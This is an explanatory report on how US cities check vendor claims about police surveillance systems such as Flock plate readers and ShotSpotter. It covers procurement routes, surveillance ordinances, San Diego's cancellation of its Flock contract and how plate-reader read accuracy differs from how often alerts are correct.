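# How local governments check what vendors claim about AI surveillance systems

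## What cities buy, what vendors claim and who is supposed to check

Local governments in the United States buy surveillance systems for their police from private companies. Most of the public record concerns four kinds: automated license plate readers, face recognition, software that predicts where crime will happen, and gunshot detectors. Each uses software, which sellers now usually call artificial intelligence, to pick out a few items of interest from many images, sounds or crime reports. A council voting on a purchase can rarely test how well the software works, so it relies on the seller's claims about how often the system is right, how it affects crime and who can see the data. Some of these claims have been false. Several city offices help check them, but none has enough information to do it alone.

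### How the four systems work

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that turns pictures of passing vehicles into searchable records of plate, place and time. Cities mount them on poles and traffic lights or put them in police cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) describes the process. The camera photographs a vehicle, and an algorithm finds and transcribes the plate, producing a "read". The system stores the read, compares it with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find, and alerts an officer if there is a match. Before making an arrest, the officer must confirm that the record behind the match is accurate and current.

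In Los Angeles, the alert appears on the patrol car's computer and at first doesn't show why the plate is on the list, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The officer judges whether the camera read the plate correctly, looks up the record, and decides whether to stop the car. A stop can involve backup, a helicopter and drawn guns. Los Angeles keeps unmatched reads for five years, and investigators can search them after a crime. Such a search, called a lookup, may cover one agency, a state or the whole country, depending on the system.

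Face recognition on a phone compares one face with one stored image. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* explains that a police search compares an image with a list of known faces and suggests possible matches. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop camera. The software scores its similarity to every face in the database and returns the candidates, highest score first, for a person to judge. Guidance from the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security tells police to treat the result only as a lead and to review the top candidates by hand before settling on one. Live face recognition compares each passing face in a video feed with a watchlist, much as an ALPR compares plates with a hot list.

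Place-based crime prediction software uses a police department's own records of past crimes to estimate the risk of certain crimes in each small area of a city for the coming shift. It marks the riskiest areas on a map, and supervisors send patrols there. The software doesn't produce alerts that an officer can confirm or reject, and a quiet shift in a marked area doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred someone. Buyers may not recognize the product by name. SoundThinking, a police technology company, describes its ResourceRouter as a "resource management tool" that automates the planning of patrols.

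SoundThinking also sells ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector. Microphones around a neighborhood record exactly when a bang reaches each of them, and software uses those times to calculate where the sound came from. An algorithm classifies the sound, then a SoundThinking employee listens and confirms or overrules the classification, in a review meant to take less than a minute. The police receive an alert only if the employee decides the sound was gunfire, so the vendor's accuracy depends on the judgment of its own staff. In New York, the alert goes through the police department's operations division to the phones of officers in the precinct, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

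### The sellers and the size of the plate reader market

Flock Safety dominates the sale of automated license plate readers (ALPRs) to American police. The company told Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it has more than 120,000 cameras. According to a letter to Flock's competitors that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026), those cameras are in 49 states and make more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month. All of these figures come directly or indirectly from Flock.

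The other available count comes from DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras. Its crowdsourced map shows more than 130,000 ALPRs of all makes, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). If both counts were right, Flock would account for over nine-tenths of the country's readers, which is hard to believe. Los Angeles police alone have about 1,500 Axon readers inside patrol cars and 140 Motorola readers on car roofs, compared with 138 Flock cameras on poles. Volunteers can hardly map readers that move around with patrol cars, so the true total is probably well above 130,000. A federal survey found that every police department serving more than a million people was already using ALPRs in 2020.

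Flock's main rivals are Axon, known for Tasers and body cameras, and Motorola Solutions, which bought the ALPR maker Vigilant Solutions in 2019. Verkada, a smaller competitor, also sells to police. Face recognition vendors include the Japanese firm NEC, Cognitec, and Clearview AI. Commissioners in Harris County, Texas, had a contract with Clearview on their agenda in November 2026 (Thomason, 2026, *Harris County to consider AI facial recognition contract and flood mitigation funding*). More than 180 cities use SoundThinking's ShotSpotter.

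Cities are changing ALPR vendors quickly. DeFlock counts about 100 cities that have switched off Flock cameras, canceled contracts or turned down deals, but several of them went straight to another vendor. Denver moved to Axon. Fresno's council approved the same switch in December 2026, according to Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*. Lewis (2026), in *Cleveland nears deal for new license plate cameras with guardrails*, expected a vote on an Axon deal in Cleveland on December 7. A city that switches vendors has new claims to check. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that Motorola also runs a nationwide sharing system and, for an extra charge, gives police access to billions of license plate reads from cameras on tow trucks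 and other private vehicles.

### Five kinds of claim

Vendors' most familiar claims are about accuracy. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* gives the system a "97% aggregate accuracy rate" for 2019 to 2021, with false positives below 0.5%. According to the page, customers reported those false positives, so a false alarm that no police department reported would not count against the product.

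A second kind of claim concerns the effect on crime. Flock told Axios that its cameras had aided about a million police investigations in a year and helped find some 10,000 missing people. "Aided" could describe a search that produced the decisive lead or one that confirmed what the detective already knew, and the total doesn't show how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras.

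Vendors also make claims about data sharing, product features and security. Flock Safety states on its website that customers control whether and how others see their data. Its chief executive told the press in Colorado that the company had no federal contracts, before a pilot program with federal agencies came to light. Flock's security chief told the council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, that the system made no heat map of a vehicle's movements, a claim the company had to retract.

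The fifth kind of claim, legal compliance, is the easiest to misread. In June 2025 Flock announced a tool that withholds Illinois camera data from a search when the officer's typed reason points to a purpose that Illinois law forbids, such as enforcing another state's abortion ban. The announcement may describe the software accurately, but it doesn't show that a city's own use is lawful. The filter relies on what officers type, which is often very little. According to the ACLU of Maine, a committed critic of Flock, one Oregon department gave "investigation" as the reason for 111 searches in September 2025 and "hehehe" for 20.

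### Who inside a city sees what

The table shows roughly who usually knows what, though arrangements differ from city to city. In it, a network audit log is the record of searches that outside agencies ran on a city's data, and the CJIS requirements are the FBI's security rules for systems that hold criminal justice information.

| Office | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Police department | Alerts, its own searches, the cases where the system helped | The vendor's test data; outside searches, unless someone pulls the network audit log |
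| Purchasing office | Price, competing offers, compliance with buying rules | Whether the product works; equipment that comes free |
| City attorney | Contract wording and liability | Settings after signature; agreements that nobody sends over |
| IT office | User accounts, CJIS paperwork | What the vendor's staff can open on the vendor's servers |
| Council | A staff report, a vendor presentation, public comment | Logs, failed alerts, the live system |
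| Auditor | Almost any city record, but after the purchase | Whatever the department never wrote down |
| Privacy board, where one exists | The draft use policy (the written rules on who may use the system and for what) | Daily practice |

Los Angeles had several of these gaps at once. Axon's storage system cannot search reads by plate, so the police department searches them through Flock's software. When the inspector general asked for the agreement governing Flock's handling of that data, the department could not produce one, although the state auditor had told it in 2020 to put data safeguards into its ALPR contracts. After the Palisades Fire of January 2025, the department received 50 Flock cameras on free loan, and the city attorney's signature line on the loan document is blank. The police foundation, a private charity, bought 49 more with money from homeowners' associations. The department's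 IT bureau reviews officers' search terms every month, but it does so for administrative compliance, not to catch misconduct, and keeps no formal record of what it finds. The department's Audit Division has published one report on ALPRs, in 2022.

An audit of the underlying records can reveal problems that a contract's own performance measure misses. New York's contract with ShotSpotter measured how much gunfire the system missed but not how many of its alerts were false, and the vendor usually met that standard. The New York City Comptroller compared alerts with what officers found on arrival and reported that between 8% and 20% were confirmed shootings in the sampled months of 2022 and 2023. The police department rejects this measure, partly because later evidence may confirm a shooting that officers could not confirm at the scene, though it does not track how often that happens. The figures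 came late, since the city had signed its first agreement in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million by mid-2023. Some places have checked earlier. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* lists a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, with an academic evaluation, and a review in Portland, Oregon, before any installation.

### Why the council hears from the people who want the sale

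At the time of the vote, the vendor knows the product and the police department knows its own plans for using it, but nobody else has had much reason or opportunity to learn about either. The department typically writes the staff report and the vendor sends someone to answer questions, so the two parties that favor the purchase supply most of the facts.

Police departments can also repeat a vendor's description to officials in their own words. In the City of Oakland's *October 3 Meeting Packet*, the police describe ShotSpotter as notifying dispatchers of "verified gunshot events". The people who verify these events work for ShotSpotter, but a council member reading that description under a police heading could easily take it for a police finding.

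Departments often lack the numbers themselves, so they are not necessarily hiding anything. In June 2025 Los Angeles police gave their civilian board a technology report that stressed the value of ALPRs, particularly in follow-up investigations. A year later the inspector general found that the department did not accurately record what officers did after an alert. The software in patrol cars entered "no action taken" whenever an officer did not select an outcome, and the roof cameras recorded no outcomes. The board therefore could not have learned from the department how often an alert led to anything. This finding does not refute the earlier report, because it concerns alerts and not detective work.

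Existing contracts also give vendors an advantage. Many police forces already use Axon's body cameras and evidence storage, and Stanley describes a strategy of bundling products into long contracts, which makes Axon's next product the convenient one for the department to recommend.

Some claims can be checked without technical skill. In 2021 Flock told the council of Urbana, Illinois, that it had worked with groups like the ACLU on the design of its system. The ACLU denies that it or any of its affiliates ever did so, and a call to the ACLU before the meeting would have raised doubts about the claim.

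### False statements, bad settings and misuse

When data ends up where it should not, or police stop the wrong car, the vendor, the city or an individual officer may be the cause, and people tend to conflate these causes in public debate.

A vendor's statement of fact is a misrepresentation if it was untrue when the vendor made it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The Oshkosh answer was a misrepresentation. To prove one, a city needs to establish the exact words, the date, and what the product did on that date. Statements that are true but incomplete are harder to deal with. After reports that federal immigration agents were getting Flock data through friendly local police, Flock said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no "direct access". The ACLU of Maine calls this misleading, with good reason, but a city trying to leave a contract over it would probably have a weaker case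 than Oshkosh had.

The city may instead have chosen a setting badly. Axon lets each police department decide how long to keep its reads, so a department that keeps them for years is responsible for the size of its archive. *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* (Wood, 2026) reports that Dallas police are buying cameras that come with face recognition but say they do not plan to use it. The department is responsible for keeping to that plan. The evidence in such cases is the system's configuration history, which shows who switched on what and when.

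Officer misuse is a separate problem because it can occur even when the system works as sold and its settings are sensible. Fortune (2026) reports the arrest of an officer who had made more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026. Search logs can reveal this kind of misuse if someone reviews them.

One incident can raise questions about an officer's conduct, a city's oversight and a vendor's claims. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an officer with searching his girlfriend's license plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, entering "investigation" as the reason each time. According to a letter from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Flock's audit systems did not catch him, and a private citizen discovered the searches by looking up his own plate on a public website. The question for the city is whether the department was reviewing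 its logs. If anyone had promised the department that the software would flag such searches, the case would also be evidence against that promise. Flock did not make misuse detection mandatory for all customers until August 2026.

Some errors belong to none of these groups. Hawley also wrote in his letter that Los Angeles dropped Flock after an audit showed that officers had stopped 161 cars wrongly flagged as stolen. But the inspector general reported that the alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, not Flock's, and did not state that officers stopped every car. In two months of 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but later investigation found that the vehicles were not stolen. A city that tested only how accurately its cameras read plates would have counted all 161 alerts as correct. The inspector general named slow record updates as one cause of such errors,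 because a plate can stay on the hot list after the owner has the car back.

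## How a purchase reaches the council, or avoids it

A city without special rules for surveillance buys license plate readers through the same process as garbage trucks. That process is meant to get a fair price and prevent favoritism, so the scrutiny a system gets depends mostly on its price and who is paying, and a system that costs the city nothing may never come before the council.

### Routes into a city

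The table lists the usual routes. Limits and exceptions differ from city to city.

| Route | How it works | Review it usually triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive bidding | The city publishes its requirements and scores the offers | Purchasing staff compare price and promised features; the council votes on large contracts |
| Sole-source purchase | The city awards a contract without inviting competing offers | Staff justify in writing why only one vendor will do; the council votes on large contracts |
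| Cooperative purchasing | The city buys under a contract that another government or a buying group has already bid | Purchasing staff confirm that the city may use the contract |
| Free pilot or loan | The vendor supplies equipment at no charge | Often none, as there is no spending to approve |
| Police foundation gift | A private charity pays for the equipment | A vote to accept the gift, where local rules require one |
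| Federal grant | Federal money covers some or all of the cost | A vote to accept or spend the money |
| Contract below the threshold | The price stays under the amount that needs a council vote | The department or purchasing office signs alone |
| New feature under an old contract | The vendor adds a function, or the police start using one | A vote if the price rises enough, otherwise none |

None of these reviews requires a vendor to prove that its product works. Competitive bidding comes closest, because a city can require a live demonstration, but it can also score only the written promises. In cooperative purchasing, the bidding was run elsewhere, for a buyer with different roads and needs. A city can also easily keep a contract under the threshold for council approval, as Denver did when it extended its Flock contract.

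A grant usually brings a council vote, but the vote is often more about the money than the system. In September 2026 the council of Oceanside, California, voted 4-1 to spend $30,000 of a $57,000 federal grant on maintaining its 18 Flock cameras, according to inewsource (2026). The cameras were already installed, and a member who doubted them had to vote against using grant money that cost the city nothing.

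A pilot could be a city's best test of a system, since the equipment runs on its own streets, but it can also be a sales technique. GovTech's *Austin Weighs Pause of IT Consolidation, Adopts Surveillance Rules* reports that Austin's parks department tried out camera trailers against car burglaries, and that a proposed contract worth up to $2 million followed. City staff said that several parks had seen less crime "during or after" the trailers' stay. That standard is loose, because with several parks and two periods to choose from, some would show a drop by chance. Loans and gifts, such as those that brought Flock cameras to Los Angeles, have no purchase price to attract attention and may come with no evaluation at all.

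Adding to a vendor's existing contract is easier than starting a new one. Stockton's council voted 7-0 in March 2026 to add police drones to its Flock agreement, at a cost of $3.15 million, and to extend the agreement to 2031 (Stocktonia, 2026). With an amendment like this, the vendor normally doesn't have to compete for the added work, even though drones have little in common with plate readers. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board warned that pending proposals would put the police department's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on one company's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

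### What a surveillance ordinance adds

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires council approval, a written use policy and regular reports for surveillance technology. Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco and San Diego have had one for some years. Austin passed its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act in April 2026. Nearby Pflugerville followed in October, after canceling its Flock contract (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

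These laws base review on the type of technology instead of the price. The City of Palo Alto's *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018) requires a council vote on new surveillance contracts of any amount, and on grant applications and donations. Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a February resolution, told staff that the city's ordinance had to require approval before a department acquires such technology, accepts outside funds for it, agrees to share it with an outside body, or uses what it already has in a way the council has not approved. On paper, that covers every route in the table. The council passed the ordinance 10-0 with one member absent, according to the local vote tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

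The steps that follow are similar in most places. In San Diego, a department holds a community meeting in every council district where the equipment would go, writes a use policy and an impact report, presents both to the Privacy Advisory Board, and then asks the council for approval, according to the city. Each step requires a different kind of evidence, and less than a resident might assume.

**The impact report** describes how the technology works, what it costs, what the alternatives are and how it could affect residents. Few police departments can inspect a vendor's software, so the description of how it works probably comes from the vendor. A model bill from the ACLU (2024) would make the report legally enforceable, which would give staff a reason to check the vendor's claims before repeating them.

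Austin uses a privacy impact assessment, which the city manager's staff prepare in consultation with the information security chief and the city attorney's office. The resolution lists ten factors that weigh against a finding of low risk, none of which concerns accuracy. Nine concern how a system collects and handles data. The tenth is a history of frequent violations connected with the technology, including in other cities, so staff have to look for evidence that the vendor did not supply.

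*Flock on Austin's path for safer public tech*, a paid article on Axios by Flock Safety, shows the effect of that omission. Flock lists a default retention period of 30 days and audit logs that nobody can edit, both of which Austin's review would cover. Flock also states that its cameras can read plates on cars moving at up to 100 miles an hour and from as far as 75 feet, and that its technology helps solve more than 700,000 crimes a year. The resolution does not require anyone to test the claims about plate reading and solved crimes before the council votes.

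**The use policy** is more useful for checking claims about features and data. In Austin, it must describe the system's artificial intelligence functions, name the outsiders who can access the data, including the vendor, and state whether the vendor has to open its records to auditors. The relevant provisions then go into the contract, so a vendor that has assured the police that its staff cannot see the data would have to sign a contract that says so.

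**The advisory board**, where a city has one, can call experts whom the vendor did not choose. At a November 2025 meeting of San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board, Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that Flock's system shares data by default and that customers have to act to restrict it (*Minutes of Meeting*, 2025). This is compatible with Flock's statement that customers control their data, but a council would want to know both. Boards can only advise, however. Berkeley's city manager can proceed with a policy even if the city's police review commission opposes it. Boards also need the papers in time. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board had to give its advice in March 2026 but received Flock's master contract only on the afternoon of March 10.

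**The council vote** comes next. Austin's draft ordinance gave the public and the council two weeks to review the assessment, policy and proposed contract. The sponsor, Mayor Pro Tem José "Chito" Vela, moved to extend this to four weeks, arguing in *Item 29* that one meeting period was too short for such technical material. Council member Marc Duchen had made a similar complaint about the TRUST Act itself in February, saying that members new to the 17-page resolution had had about three days to understand it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework*.

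Austin does not require an assessment of whether a system works until **the annual report**, which must also cover costs, rule violations and data sharing. By then the city has bought the system, and city staff write the assessment. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors added an outside check to its 2019 law by requiring the Controller, the city's auditor, to examine every year whether departments follow their policies. Austin's reporting requirement also has a drafting problem. Read literally, the resolution requires the detailed report only for technology that the council approved in the previous fiscal year, so the city could stop reporting on a system after its first report.

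Austin also leaves some decisions to staff. The council does not vote if the assessment finds minimal risk. The city manager approves the use policies for systems the city already owned, and departments have 270 days to get that approval or stop using the systems.

### San Diego and Flock

A decade ago, before it had a surveillance ordinance, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The project, run by the Sustainability Department, was meant to inform residents about traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realize that 3,000 of the lights had cameras. They began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018, and by late summer 2020, after a campaign by privacy and civil rights groups, the whole system was off. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant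 advocacy group that was part of the later campaign against Flock.

San Diego acquired its second system, of 500 cameras, under the TRUST Ordinance, the city's surveillance law. On September 29, 2023, the city signed the main contract with Ubicquia, which supplied the streetlight cameras. Flock supplied the plate reading as Ubicquia's subcontractor. The contract was sole-source, so the city took on Flock without inviting offers from Flock's rivals.

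In November 2025 the Privacy Advisory Board voted unanimously to advise the council to stop using plate readers until the police had made a long list of changes to their annual surveillance report. The board also found that both Flock and the police were violating the ordinance. At the same meeting it supported the department's revised use policy, provided that the police made further changes. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*.

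The council considered the matter on December 9, with more than 100 speakers. Members questioned the city attorney, the information security chief, the purchasing director and a Flock representative for more than two hours, the Times of San Diego (2025) reports. This was a more serious examination than most vendors face, but the council's evidence of the benefits was mainly the police department's own figures: about 600 investigations, more than 400 arrests and $6 million in recovered property. Opponents pointed to an error in Flock's program that had let other California agencies search San Diego's data. The council approved continued use of the readers 5-3.

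The next day, Council President Joe LaCava and his deputy Kent Lee asked the police to look at other vendors. Their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025), cited a change at the federal level and the resulting community concern about data, particularly about Flock. They wanted a request for information, which collects details from vendors but doesn't award a contract. This would, in effect, provide the comparison that the sole-source purchase had skipped two years earlier.

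That same month, the police signed a contract for another Flock product without telling the board. Flock Nova lets officers search plate reads, video, emergency calls and police records in one place. The first year was free, and later years were priced at $230,000 each. Axios' *Scoop* obtained the contract through a records request, and the board learned of it from the reporter. The police said Nova was exempt because it only analyzes data from surveillance technology the city has already approved. That seems to conflict with the contract, which also provides "open source intelligence" and data from other police agencies. The board had no chance to object, because it does not decide what is exempt. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," its chair, Tim Blood, told Axios. The police say they never activated Nova and no longer plan to.

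### What moved the votes in San Diego

Council member Stephen Whitburn had voted for the license plate readers in 2025. On October 13, 2026, he announced that he wanted to cancel the contract, which gave opponents a majority, according to *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026). The budget committee voted unanimously on October 21 to advance the cancellation. *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (Bowen, 2026) noted that the mayor could still veto it.

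News of alleged misuse followed. *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports that the police department's Internal Affairs unit had used the plate readers to track one of the department's own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. Some less complete coverage instead described an officer who may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. The police replied that Internal Affairs had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations and that department policy allowed it. If the police are right, the problem lay in the city's own rules, not in the software or a disobedient officer.

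Council members Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support after the news. Campillo had called abandoning plate readers "short-sighted" the year before, according to the Times of San Diego. Their switch made the majority veto-proof, and the mayor announced he would not use his veto. LaCava moved the item up from December, and on November 16 the council voted 7-0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorization. Officers lost access by noon the next day. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost to the city.

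A majority against Flock existed a month before the vote, and the Internal Affairs case did not create it. The case added two votes, removed the threat of a veto and brought the decision forward by a few weeks. Campillo's explanation concerned only the police department's conduct and did not mention any false statement by Flock.

It is harder to tell how much of the earlier opposition concerned the vendor. At the December 2025 meeting, one person held up a sign reading "Flock lied". Tamrat reports that Bridgette Browning, president of the regional labor council, accused the company of hiding a pilot program with federal border authorities. But residents also feared the federal immigration crackdown and distrusted the police, and those worries would apply to another company's cameras. That evening the council also ended authorization for the Smart Streetlights cameras, but only by 5-2, so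 two members who rejected the plate readers were willing to keep cameras on the same poles. This suggests that Flock, plate reading or the police department's use of it bothered them more than public cameras did. None of these accounts mentions a failed test of the product.

### Whether the ordinances change decisions

San Diego's ordinance mattered most because it made the council vote again every year. Without the annual review, members who changed their minds would have needed another way to reopen a five-year contract. The advisory board had less immediate effect, since the council approved the plate readers a month after the board advised stopping. Oakland's council also seemed ready to buy about $2 million of Flock cameras against its privacy commission's advice, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*, and two commissioners resigned. A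 committee then split 2-2 in November 2025 after more than three hours of comment and discussion, as reported in Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The tie delayed the contract but did not finally reject it, and residents at the meeting may well have had more influence than the commission.

A city also doesn't need an ordinance to drop a vendor. Austin declined to renew its plate reader program the year before it passed the TRUST Act, and Pflugerville canceled its Flock contract before passing its own law. Opposition to Flock is strong across the country, so a cancellation in a city with an ordinance is weak evidence that the ordinance caused it.

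Police and their supporters object that these reviews are slow and duplicate checks that purchasing, legal and IT staff already make. Delay can do harm. Flock's paid article cites local officials who said that plate readers could have helped in a May investigation in Austin. But Austin had ended its program before the TRUST Act existed, so the new review didn't cause the lack of readers. The council still took the worry about delay and lost tools seriously enough to order a study, one year in, of whether the ordinance blocks useful tools, according to Citizen Portal's *Austin Council adopts 'Trust Act' to add privacy reviews* (2026), an AI-written meeting summary.

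The complaint about duplication is weaker. Purchasing and legal staff check prices and contract wording, and a free pilot gives them little to check. In the Nova case, the only body set up to ask about surveillance learned of the contract after the police had signed it. The police have a better argument about volume. San Diego's council voted on 54 technologies in one evening in December 2025, and it can hardly have examined most of them properly. If a city reserved full review for the riskiest systems, and someone outside the police department decided which those were, it would probably learn more about its vendors while reducing the work for police.

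## Testing the accuracy of license plate readers

A council that asks how accurate a plate reader is can get very different answers, all of them true, depending on what is measured. Software that reads 99% of plates correctly can still send officers alerts that are wrong half the time. Vendors tend to quote the share of plates read correctly, but the share of alerts that are correct matters more to drivers, because officers stop cars in response to alerts.

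### What an accuracy figure counts

Read accuracy is the share of plates that the software transcribes correctly. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on how a correct alert is defined. One definition requires only that the car carry the plate number on the hot list. A stricter one also requires that police still want the car. The 161 Los Angeles alerts for cars that were not stolen were correct only under the first definition.

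According to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), Flock claims that its cameras accurately capture 93% of the plates that pass them. This figure often comes up in arguments about Flock, but it measures reads and can't be used to work out how many alerts are right. The institute, a law firm that represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over plate readers, applies the other 7% to Flock's 20 billion monthly scans and gets well over a billion inaccurate readings. That may be too high, because some of the 7% could be plates that the cameras missed altogether, which produce no reading.

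Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a public relations firm's analysis that traces the 93% to a lawsuit, lists three other figures that Flock publishes: plate capture above 98%, character accuracy above 96% and identification of the issuing state above 97%. If the software reads each character correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it reads all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96 to the seventh power). In practice, dirt or a plate frame often obscures several characters at once, so the share of plates read perfectly would be somewhat higher.

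By the same arithmetic, software would need to read about 99% of characters correctly to get 93% of plates right. Flock has not publicly explained the difference between its 93% and 96% figures, according to Red Banyan. It also has not published its method or sample size, and it describes the test conditions only as "optimal". A city should at least ask any vendor what it counted and on what kind of road.

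### How a few misreads become many false alerts

Wanted cars are rare, so even a small error rate on other cars can produce as many false alerts as true ones. Suppose a city's cameras make 1,000,000 reads, of which 100 are of stolen cars on the hot list, and the software misreads 1% of plates. It sends true alerts for 99 of the stolen cars, but it also misreads about 10,000 other plates. Most of these misreads match nothing on the hot list, so they trigger no alert. Officers get 10 false alerts if one in 1,000 of the misreads matches a listed plate, and 100 if one in 100 does.

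| Plates misread | Misreads that match a listed plate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts right about the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 7% | 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 70 | 57% |
| 7% | 1 in 100 | 93 | 700 | 12% |

All of these numbers are assumptions. The 7% rows show what Flock's 93% would imply if every failure were a misread.

The more plates police put on a hot list, the more likely a misread is to match one of them. Software also confuses similar characters, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, so its errors tend to produce plausible plate numbers. The Institute for Justice found that some officers compensate by entering several variants of one wanted plate. This should catch more wanted cars, but it should also produce more alerts for innocent drivers whose plates match a variant.

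Outdated records add errors that better cameras cannot prevent. Suppose 20 more cars in the example were still on the hot list after their owners had recovered them. The software would flag nearly all of them. In the first row, 92% of alerts would then be right about the plate, but about 77% would be for cars that were still stolen.

### Roseville's count of its own alerts

The police department in Roseville, California, checked alerts from its license plate readers against the plates in the pictures. It reported that of 1,427 alerts for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

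The 71% is the share of alerts that came from misreads, not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. In the example above, a 7% misread rate would give about the same proportion of bad alerts if one misread in 300 matched a listed plate. Still, an officer in Roseville who received an alert should have expected it to be wrong. The department doesn't report how many of the 416 cars police still wanted, so the share of alerts that were right about the car may have been lower than 29%.

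Flock blames the errors on the city's request for a "particularly unique deployment", according to a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town*. The cameras capture only the rear of each car, and Red Banyan reports that Flock also describes them as older models, mounted higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. This explanation may well be true, and it is a good reason to test on site, because Roseville's officers had to rely on the cameras as installed. The count covers alerts from 2023 and 2024, but the problem continued after that. In April 2025, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

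The department says its checks are the reason it has had no wrongful stops. A dispatcher compares the picture with the listed plate and calls the agency that listed it to ask whether it is still looking for the car. An officer then has to see the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher. Roseville received about 14 alerts a week, so these checks were manageable. Los Angeles patrol cars received more than 800 a day, many of them duplicates.

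Flock Safety's policy calls incomplete or inaccurate readings "infrequent". Even if errors are rare overall, the software can misread the same plate repeatedly. According to Red Banyan, it misread one Roseville resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that the staff had memorized the plate. Jalopnik asks what would happen if someone later stole that car, since officers have learned to ignore alerts about it.

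### What the Los Angeles review measured

The most detailed public review of alerts, by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, covers August and September 2025. The department's cameras made 210,568,103 plate reads in those two months, and its data contained 50,180 alerts (50,183 in another passage of the review). These totals can't be used to calculate an alert rate because the reads came from every make of camera, while the alerts came only from the Axon cameras inside patrol cars.

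The alerts concerned 5,911 different plates, or about eight alerts per plate, partly because when several patrol cars are at one scene, each receives its own alert. Police recovered 337 stolen cars. By another count, 68 stops led to 74 arrests, and officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of those stops. The 161 correct plate matches on cars that were not stolen are from the same two months.

People can turn those 161 cases into very different error rates:

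| Compared with | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered cars plus cars found not stolen | 161 ÷ (161 + 337) | 32.3% | Every plate whose status nobody recorded |
| All plates that set off an alert | 161 ÷ 5,911 | 2.7% | Nothing, but it treats every unchecked plate as a correct alert |

Red Banyan uses the higher figure and writes that 161 of 498 alerts were false. The inspector general does not give 498 as a total. It is the sum of two outcomes, and the great majority of plates had neither. The record shows "no action taken", the software's default entry, for 4,575 plates. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action did not match what had happened. Only 154 plates fall outside these two groups, which is fewer than 161, so the categories must overlap.

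The 2.7% is best treated as a minimum, since some of the unchecked cars were probably not stolen either. The 32.3% could be too high or too low, depending on which alerts officers chose to pursue. The inspector general warns that the data "cannot be considered a complete or accurate measure" of what officers did. The review also doesn't count misreads, so neither percentage shows how well Axon's cameras, or any other vendor's, read plates.

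### Who keeps the hot list

The inspector general named outdated hot list records as one cause of such errors. Records can become outdated because some entries don't expire automatically. Los Angeles patrol cars compare plates with three lists. An entry on the state's list stays until the agency that made it removes it, and the county sheriff's entries have no automatic end date either. Entries that Los Angeles police add by hand to their own list expire after three days.

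404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the department as saying that such errors "generally result from the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control". The department gave the example of another jurisdiction, or a car's owner, being slow to clear a plate. This is partly convincing, because Los Angeles police cannot delete another agency's entry from the state list. But the department has its own unit, staffed around the clock, that enters and removes the cars the department reports stolen. The review doesn't show which agencies had listed the 161 cars, so nobody can yet tell how much of the problem the department could have fixed.

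Like Senator Hawley's letter, 404 Media linked the findings to the end of the city's Flock contract and wrote that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. However, the alerts came from Axon cameras, and the review did not count how many of the flagged cars officers stopped. Any accurate camera using the same lists would have flagged the same cars, so changing vendors would not have helped the owners.

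### Wrongful stops

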